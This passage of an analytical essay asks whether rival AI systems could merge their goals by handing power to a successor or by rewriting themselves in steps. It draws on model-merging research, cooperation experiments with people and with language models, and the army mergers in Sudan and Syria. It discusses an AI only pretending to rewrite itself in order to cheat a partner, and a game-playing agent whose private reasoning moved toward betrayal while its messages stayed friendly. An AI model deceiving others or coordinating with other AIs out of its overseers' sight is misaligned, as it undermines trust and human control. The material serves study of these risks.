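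Shifting the successor's goals gradually has a similar weakness. In the steel example, moving the weight w from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the whole output from staples to paperclips. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a more general form of the problem in training language models. Some compromises can't be reached with any fixed weighted sum, because a mixture of two more extreme outcomes always scores at least as well. Behaviour can therefore jump over the compromise even when the weight moves smoothly from one goal to the other. Lu and colleagues adjust the weights during training to reach more of these outcomes. Merging AIs could do the same, but they would then have to agree on a rule for adjusting the weights as well as on the weights.

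### Merging without a successor

Two AIs might not need a successor if each can rewrite itself to adopt the same combined utility function, an alternative that Dai raised in 2008. Neither AI would then have to hand over its assets or shut down.

If the AIs change their values gradually, each takes the last step with different values from those it had when it made the agreement. Suppose that A controls 50 units of resources and moves, in 100 equal steps, from caring only about paperclips to caring equally about paperclips and staples. Suppose too that each product brings diminishing returns, so that A divides its resources in proportion to how much it cares about each. The last step moves 0.25 units from paperclips to staples. The original A would count that as a loss of 0.25 units, but by then A cares almost equally about both products, so it finds the change about as bad as losing 0.0025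 units. Once both AIs have finished, they want the same things and neither has any reason to cheat.

An AI can gain by only pretending to rewrite itself. If B rewrites nothing while A changes completely, B keeps its 50 units working for its own goal and gets half of A's as well. No factory changes hands, so A can observe little that would show whether B has changed. This is why Dai worries about the last two blocs, which would have no third party to verify the rewriting.

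The two AIs could try to verify each other by reading each other's code, but *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a sceptical forum post, compares this to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. An AI might do better by rebuilding itself from scratch while its rival watches, and then handing its resources to the rebuilt version. That removes the need for a third party, but it requires two successors instead of one. Each party has to hand everything to its own, and one of them has to go first. Dai argued in 2009 that the two approaches are equivalent, since a group of machines all running one agreed procedure is effectively a single machine. A single machine in one place is more practical, because its parts don't have to recognise each other or communicate over long distances.

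### Blending two networks

Present AI systems suggest another way to rewrite minds gradually. A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large number of parameters. If two networks have the same structure, engineers can blend them by taking a weighted average of the two values for each parameter. Moving the weight from 0 to 1 turns one network into the other, in steps as small as the engineers choose. If behaviour changed as gradually as the parameters, two AIs could move towards each other in equally small steps until they met halfway.

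Blending two networks that developers trained separately usually doesn't produce a working successor. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) blended pairs of language models and measured how well the blends predicted text. For models with a billion parameters, the worst blend gave the correct next word only about a hundredth of the probability that the originals gave it. The two networks store similar skills in different internal arrangements, so averaging them produces mostly nonsense. When Li and Shen first rearranged the insides of both networks, without changing what either one does, the worst blend gave the correct word about four fifths of the original probability. However, the method needs networks with compatible structures, and one pair of models with seven billion parameters still had a much larger gap between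 the blend and the originals.

The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that networks blend far more easily when they share their early training. Experiments in *Diffract* (2026) blended models that started from the same network and then specialised in fields such as mathematics or following instructions. When the shared training was short, the blends performed worse than a straight line between the two specialists would predict. With 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of shared training, they came close to that prediction, and with several trillion they exceeded it. Two rival AIs from different developers would have no such common origin, unless one developer had stolen the other's model.

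Even if general ability changes smoothly during a merger, a particular trait may not. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) studied models trained to give bad medical advice, which had, as a side effect, started giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They blended the changes from this training with those from another round of training and measured how much of the side effect remained.

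| Partner's share of the blend | Side effect remaining if the partner lacks it | Side effect remaining if the partner shares it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 89% |
| 20% | 62% | 91% |
| 30% | 37% | 83% |
| 40% | 10% | 96% |
| 50% | 1% | 95% |

The bad medical advice was more durable than the wider side effect. When the harmless partner's share was 40 per cent, 37 per cent of the advice remained but only 10 per cent of the side effect. The ability to extract a secret word from another model rose almost in a straight line as Zhou and Rodolà added back a missing component. So some traits change in proportion while others collapse, and nobody can tell from the mixing ratio which way a trait will behave.

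If an AI's distinctive goals behaved like the side effect, A would lose nine tenths of its influence well before the halfway point. It would want to stop around a quarter of the way, where each further step would reduce its influence the most. Goals that both AIs already shared would survive, but the AIs never disagreed about those.

*LEMUR* (2026) includes a small experiment that comes closest to a merger of rivals. It trained two controllers for a simulated running robot, each to satisfy a different teacher. One teacher weighted two objectives 60 to 40, and the other weighted them 40 to 60. Although the controllers started from identical parameters and had similar goals, every blend of their parameters, including the equal one, did poorly by both teachers' standards, so averaging two agents' parameters evidently does not average their goals.

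All these networks are far simpler than the AIs in a merger, and none of them had anything to gain by cheating. A more capable AI might find a curved path between two networks along which behaviour does change evenly, but the parties would have to test each point on it. *Diffract* reports that training one model on a mixture of data works better than blending models trained on each kind separately, which for now favours building a new successor.

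## What experiments and real mergers of rival forces show

The networks in those blending experiments had nothing to gain or lose from the result. The evidence about cheating comes from people, and more recently from language models, playing games for money or points. None of the games reproduces a merger, in which each side permanently gives up its means of defence, but several test one part of the argument. Two countries have also tried to merge rival armies in stages, with far more at stake than in the games.

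### A minute cut into steps

Friedman and Oprea tested the effect of step size on students paired at random for 60-second rounds. A clock on the screen showed everyone when the round would end. Players earned 10 points for mutual cooperation, 14 or 18 for betraying a cooperator, and 4 or 8 for mutual betrayal. In some sessions they made one decision for the whole minute, in others they made one in each of eight steps, and in others they could switch whenever they liked.

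Once the students were used to the game, pairs with a single decision never cooperated. Both players cooperated about 30 per cent of the time with eight steps and nearly 80 per cent when they could switch freely. Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of steps from two to sixty. Cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the steps got shorter, from a little above zero with two steps to nearly the free-switching level with sixty.

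The 30 per cent is an average of very different rounds. With eight steps, many rounds had no mutual cooperation, while in about a third of rounds the pair cooperated at least three quarters of the time. Moderately small steps made cooperation possible for only some pairs. The students also had more than thirty rounds to practise, whereas two AIs would merge once.

The stakes were tiny. When betrayal paid 14 points, at 5 cents a point, a player who betrayed a cooperator in the last of eight steps gained 2.5 cents. In the last of sixty steps the gain was a third of a cent, or about 0.7 per cent of what a cooperating player earned in the whole round. Students had little reason to care about a third of a cent, but an AI might care about 0.7 per cent of everything it stood to gain from a merger.

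Friedman and Oprea explain their results with Radner's idea of players who overlook small gains. Suppose a player plans to cooperate until the last step unless the other betrays first. If betrayal yields 14 points and mutual betrayal yields 4, a player following this plan can lose at most 8 points divided by the number of steps, however early the other betrays. That is 1 point with eight steps and 0.13 with sixty, so waiting becomes nearly safe. On this account, finer steps move late betrayal closer to the end and make it worth less, but don't eliminate it.

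The experiment also changed two things at once, because shorter steps made each betrayal smaller and let the other player respond sooner. We therefore can't infer from it how much small steps would help two AIs that are slow to notice a breach.

### Steps that nobody could see

Cooperation rose in two experiments that included small steps the other players couldn't see. This is unexpected if small steps work because each side can stop when the other cheats, since they should then help only when the sides can watch each other.

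The older one uses a game that *Stepwise disarmament and sudden destruction in a two-person game* (Pilisuk and Rapoport, 1964) proposed as a research tool. In the follow-up, *War Hawks and Peace Doves* (Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues), 128 male students played in 64 pairs. Each player had 20 tokens, and half the pairs saw a missile on one side of each token and a factory on the other. A player who turned a missile into a factory lost 1 unit, and the other player gained 2.

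Each pair played 55 games, some in a short version and some in a long one. In the short version, each player chose in one move how many tokens to turn. In the long version, each player had twenty moves, could turn at most two tokens per move, and learned nothing about the other's choices until all twenty were over. The two versions are strategically identical because only the final count matters and neither player can react to the other during the game. Half the pairs played 15 long games and then 40 short ones, and the others did the reverse.

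By the last five games, 26 pairs were disarming almost completely, 17 were hardly disarming, and 21 were in between. Pairs that had begun with the long version were clearly more likely to be among the 26. Pilisuk and colleagues guessed that a slower decision gave the players time to see that they shared an interest. They also raised the possibility that someone with twenty chances to act finds it hard to keep doing nothing. Neither explanation would apply to an AI that sees at once that the two versions are the same.

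The second experiment tested the completion bonus, the extra benefit that can make the last contribution to a joint project worthwhile. Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007), in *Giving Little by Little*, put students in groups of three and gave each student six chips. A player earned 10 cents for each chip they kept, while each chip they gave to a common account earned every group member 5 cents. Nobody could take a chip back. In some sessions, each member also received a 10-cent bonus once the account held 12 chips.

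Suppose each member gives one chip in each of four rounds, and everyone stops giving if someone holds back. The table shows what a member earns by keeping to this plan and by breaking it.

| Round in which a player stops giving | Earnings from stopping | Earnings from finishing, with the bonus | Earnings from finishing, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 cents | 90 cents | 80 cents |
| 2 | 75 cents | 90 cents | 80 cents |
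| 3 | 80 cents | 90 cents | 80 cents |
| 4 | 85 cents | 90 cents | 80 cents |

Nobody gains by stopping when there is a bonus, but without it a player gains 5 cents by withholding the last chip, so players have no reason to give the earlier chips either. When the whole project takes a single round, theory predicts that nobody gives anything, with or without the bonus.

The students gave significantly more over four rounds than in one, but the bonus was not critical to the increase. Duffy and colleagues also ran four-round sessions in which players did not learn what the others had given. These players gave about as much as those who did learn this, and more than those in the one-round game. So dividing a contribution seems to make people more generous, but the increase in this experiment is not explained by either of the reasons theorists gave, Schelling's mutual testing and Marx and Matthews's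 bonus.

### What people do near a known end

Friedman and Oprea summarise several experiments in which people played many ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against changing opponents, always knowing which round was last. With experience, most players cooperated in the early rounds. Cooperation began to break down around the fifth round and was rare after the eighth.

Unravelling therefore happens but stops partway. In one of these experiments, cooperation fell steadily and had not quite disappeared even in the last round. This doesn't fit one possible explanation, that selfish players imitate honest ones until near the end, because that theory predicts a fairly abrupt collapse. Friedman and Oprea call incomplete unravelling a puzzle.

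Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, describes an experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó that compared games of a known length with games that ended at random but lasted just as long on average. Players cooperated more when there was a chance of another round, and the number of rounds alone did not explain the difference. This is good evidence for the coin-tossing schedules, at least among people, though the players gave up nothing that would have weakened them in the next round.

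### When power is about to shift

A long future can also make fighting more likely. In an experiment with 72 students, Tingley tested Fearon's prediction that a party losing strength is more likely to fight if it is patient.

Player A proposed how to divide a prize worth 1, and player B accepted or refused. A refusal cost each player 0.2 and started a lottery whose winner took the prize in that period and every later one. A had a 30 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first period and 70 per cent from the second period on. The chance of reaching another period was 0.3 for half the students and 0.7 for the other half. According to the model, B should refuse every first offer, even the whole prize, when that chance is 0.7. When it is 0.3, A should offer 0.73 and B should accept.

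| First offers (second half of the session) | Refused when another period was unlikely | Refused when another period was likely |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more | 35% | 61% |

The difference across all offers might be chance, but the difference among generous offers is too large to be chance. The refusal rates themselves fit the model less well. When another period was unlikely, the model predicts no fighting, yet B refused half the time, partly because A's average offer was only 0.63. When another period was likely, B accepted more than a third of the offers it should have refused under the model.

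Tingley used only one size of shift, a jump from 30 to 70 per cent, so the experiment did not test whether a series of small shifts would have kept the peace. It does support Fearon's prediction about patience. A second group of students played the game either before or after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture refused slightly more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

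People also attack when they have nothing to gain. Pilisuk (1984), in *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, extended the disarmament game so that players could ask to inspect each other's weapons, refuse an inspection or launch a surprise attack. Some players struck first out of fear of the other side, even when the attack had almost no chance of success. Some used inspections to deceive. When Pilisuk replaced one player with a stooge who either matched the other's moves or followed a conciliatory strategy, the real players moved markedly towards disarmament.

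A schedule that makes every breach unprofitable doesn't protect against a rival who breaches out of fear. An AI could make the same mistake without feeling fear if it overestimated the chance that its rival was about to strike.

### Language models that know the last round

Language models are the players most like the parties to an AI merger, though the likeness is slight. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the ten-round cooperation games, the prompt gave the number of rounds, so the models could work out when punishment would become impossible.

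The models used this knowledge very differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and still did so 57 per cent of the time in the tenth. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in a last round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in round one, stayed above 54 per cent through round nine, and never cooperated in round ten. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time in every round.

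Gemini 3 Pro is the most informative of these for a merger. It evidently distinguished the last round from the others, and its stated reasoning changed from trust and reputation to strategy and defection in that round. Experienced human players come to cheat in earlier rounds too, but Gemini didn't. If two merging AIs behaved like this, almost all the danger would be in the last step, and they could deal with it by making that step very small. They might not behave like this, though, because a model that reasoned one round further back would already betray in round nine.

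Claude's cooperation in the last round is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it doesn't apply backward induction to the choice. More capable successors might keep such a value, but they probably wouldn't repeat the oversight.

Cooperation rates also changed sharply, and in different directions, from one generation of models to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 per cent. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time. Developers have since released newer models, and we can't reliably predict from these figures how they would play.

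*M3-BENCH* (2026) follows a single ten-round game more closely. The two agents knew the length of the game and could exchange short messages before each move. They cooperated and stayed friendly until one defected in the last round. For several rounds before that, its private reasoning had given increasing weight to self-interest relative to cooperation. Reading that reasoning would have given the other agent some warning, but the messages and moves gave almost none. One game can't show how common this is.

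Concealing the end of a game seems to keep language models cooperating too. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the players knew which round they were in but not when the game would stop. It always stopped after 15 rounds, and in each part of the game they cooperated in 89 to 95 per cent of their valid answers. The first version of the paper said the game had a known upper limit, in which case backward induction would still have applied. The corrected version drops this claim. The study had no matching group that knew the length, so part of the cooperation may be due to the models themselves or to the messages they exchanged.

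### A mediator as a small successor

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of getting language models to cooperate. It tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, the older GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B. Each played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to maximise its own points. In a single round without any of the methods, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

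That result casts some doubt on the last-round cooperation in Affonso's data, because the choice in a known last round is the same as in a single-round game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a different model from Opus 4.6, but the instruction to maximise points may matter more than the model. An AI in a merger would presumably also be trying to maximise something.

The researchers then added one feature at a time. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which the more successful models spread through the population.

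| Feature added | Average score | Score after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with a random end | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with a record of their past behaviour | 0.32 | not calculated |
| A mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with enforced payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the repeated games, each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another. Changing this to 70 or 90 per cent made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma. That fits the theory, because with these payoffs cooperation can hold whenever the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent. Nobody tested a chance below that, where cooperation would be irrational, which would have shown whether the models were responding to the risk that the game would end.

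The mediator is the closest thing in any of these experiments to a jointly built successor. The models proposed plans for it and voted for one. Each model could then delegate its move to the mediator or choose the move itself. Everyone could read the whole plan in advance, and the plan could depend on who had delegated. For example, a mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegated, but defect for a player who delegated alone. This is nearly the same as Dai's conditional successor, which serves whoever kept the deal.

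With a mediator, Claude and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.85 and 0.87, GPT-5.2 scored 0.76, and GPT-4o scored 0.24. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best move but then chose at random in order to be unpredictable. The higher-scoring models mostly justified cooperation by self-interest, so a conditional successor requires parties that can understand it, even if they aren't kind.

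But the software running the experiment guaranteed that the mediator would follow its plan exactly and that the payments in the contracts would be made. Two merging AIs would have to build that guarantee themselves, which is most of the difficulty of merging. The models also delegated only one move in a small game, and afterwards they were as free and as strong as before.

Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, says that these rankings compare particular designs and may change with others. It is still unclear whether the cooperation would survive stronger agents or agents skilled at deception. In a related experiment, language models tended to cooperate more when they received a higher score for similarity to the other player, and it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful test or from random numbers. A merger in which the parties trusted each other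 for such reasons would be easy to exploit.

### Sudan's dispute over two years or ten

Players in laboratory experiments risk a few cents and can leave after an hour. Sudan and Syria show how step-by-step mergers go when the parties risk their lives and their power. In both countries a smaller force was to join a larger one, so whatever it gave up would strengthen its rival. Both cases are therefore closer to Fearon's model of concessions than to a merger into a new successor.

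In Sudan the two forces were the army, under Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary organisation under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo. They had seized power together in October 2021. In December 2022 both leaders signed a framework agreement with civilian parties that provided for a single army but left the timetable to later talks.

The talks failed over the timetable. The army wanted to absorb the paramilitaries within about two years, and Dagalo's side wanted about ten. The two sides also disagreed about who would command the Rapid Support Forces in the meantime. The army wanted its own chief, while Dagalo's side preferred a civilian head of state. The parties planned to sign a final agreement on 1 April 2023, postponed it to 6 April and missed that date too. Fighting broke out in Khartoum on 15 April, and each side blamed the other for starting it.

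So both sides balked before any units had merged. Backward induction predicts a refusal at the first step, but the dispute over command suggests a more direct explanation. An army can absorb soldiers a few at a time, but even after ten years of small transfers, putting all the remaining units under the rival's chief would still transfer a large part of Dagalo's power on a single day.

The longer timetable was also dangerous for the army, because the Rapid Support Forces had their own income, including from gold, and could have kept recruiting during the merger.

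### Syria's dispute over whole units

The Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led alliance backed by the United States, controlled most of north-eastern Syria when the Assad government fell in December 2024. On 10 March 2025 their commander, Mazloum Abdi, and Syria's interim president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, agreed to bring the region's military and civil institutions into the state. The agreement also covered border crossings, an airport, and oil and gas fields, and set a deadline of the end of 2025.

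Some small early steps went well. The two sides exchanged prisoners, and in April fighters of the Syrian Democratic Forces left two Kurdish districts of Aleppo, where local security forces stayed behind. The main transfer stalled because Abdi wanted the fighters to join the army in their existing units, while the government wanted them to join as individuals. By the end of the year, though, the two sides were discussing larger formations.

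The form of entry mattered more than the number of soldiers. A brigade that joins whole keeps its officers and can leave whole, so its commanders give up little until somebody breaks it up, whereas fighters who join one by one lose the ability to act together almost at once. The two sides were in effect arguing about what the Kurdish commanders could still expect to gain by breaking the agreement after the transfer, and a deadline did not settle that.

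The deadline passed without a merger. In January 2026 fighting broke out in the same districts of Aleppo, and government forces then took most of the territory the Syrian Democratic Forces had held, including the cities of Raqqa and Deir ez-Zor. Many Arab fighters and tribes changed sides, and the United States made clear it now regarded the government as its main partner. A ceasefire on 18 January required the Syrian Democratic Forces' fighters to join government forces as individuals. An agreement on 30 January allowed them to form several brigades within the army and provided for integration in phases.

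The balance shifted within weeks, mostly because allies changed sides, as actors do in Powell's account. No schedule of transfers between the two main parties could have prevented that. The smaller force kept some of its units, but on terms it accepted after losing most of its territory.

### Other armies

The military mergers in Sudan and Syria are well known because they led to fighting, so they are poor guides to how often such mergers fail. After 1994, South Africa merged its old army with the guerrilla forces of the liberation movements and the armies of four nominally independent homelands, and the country did not return to war. The parties also shared power through an elected government, so the merger of the forces can't be the only reason.

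Larger comparisons are not very encouraging. In *Rebel-Military Integration and Civil War Termination*, Glassmyer and Sambanis (2008) concluded that agreements to integrate rebels into national armies had not worked as a way of building peace, and they blamed poor design and incomplete implementation. A well-designed merger might do better, but a statistical comparison can't easily show whether it would, because parties that already trust each other are more likely to carry out what they sign.

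AIs could avoid some of these armies' problems. They might count each other's chips more reliably than a government counts a militia's rifles, and they could hand command to a successor that neither of them controls. But if that successor has a single chain of command, command still has to pass to it at some point. In Sudan and Syria, the parties agreed that soldiers would move but fought before settling who would give the orders.
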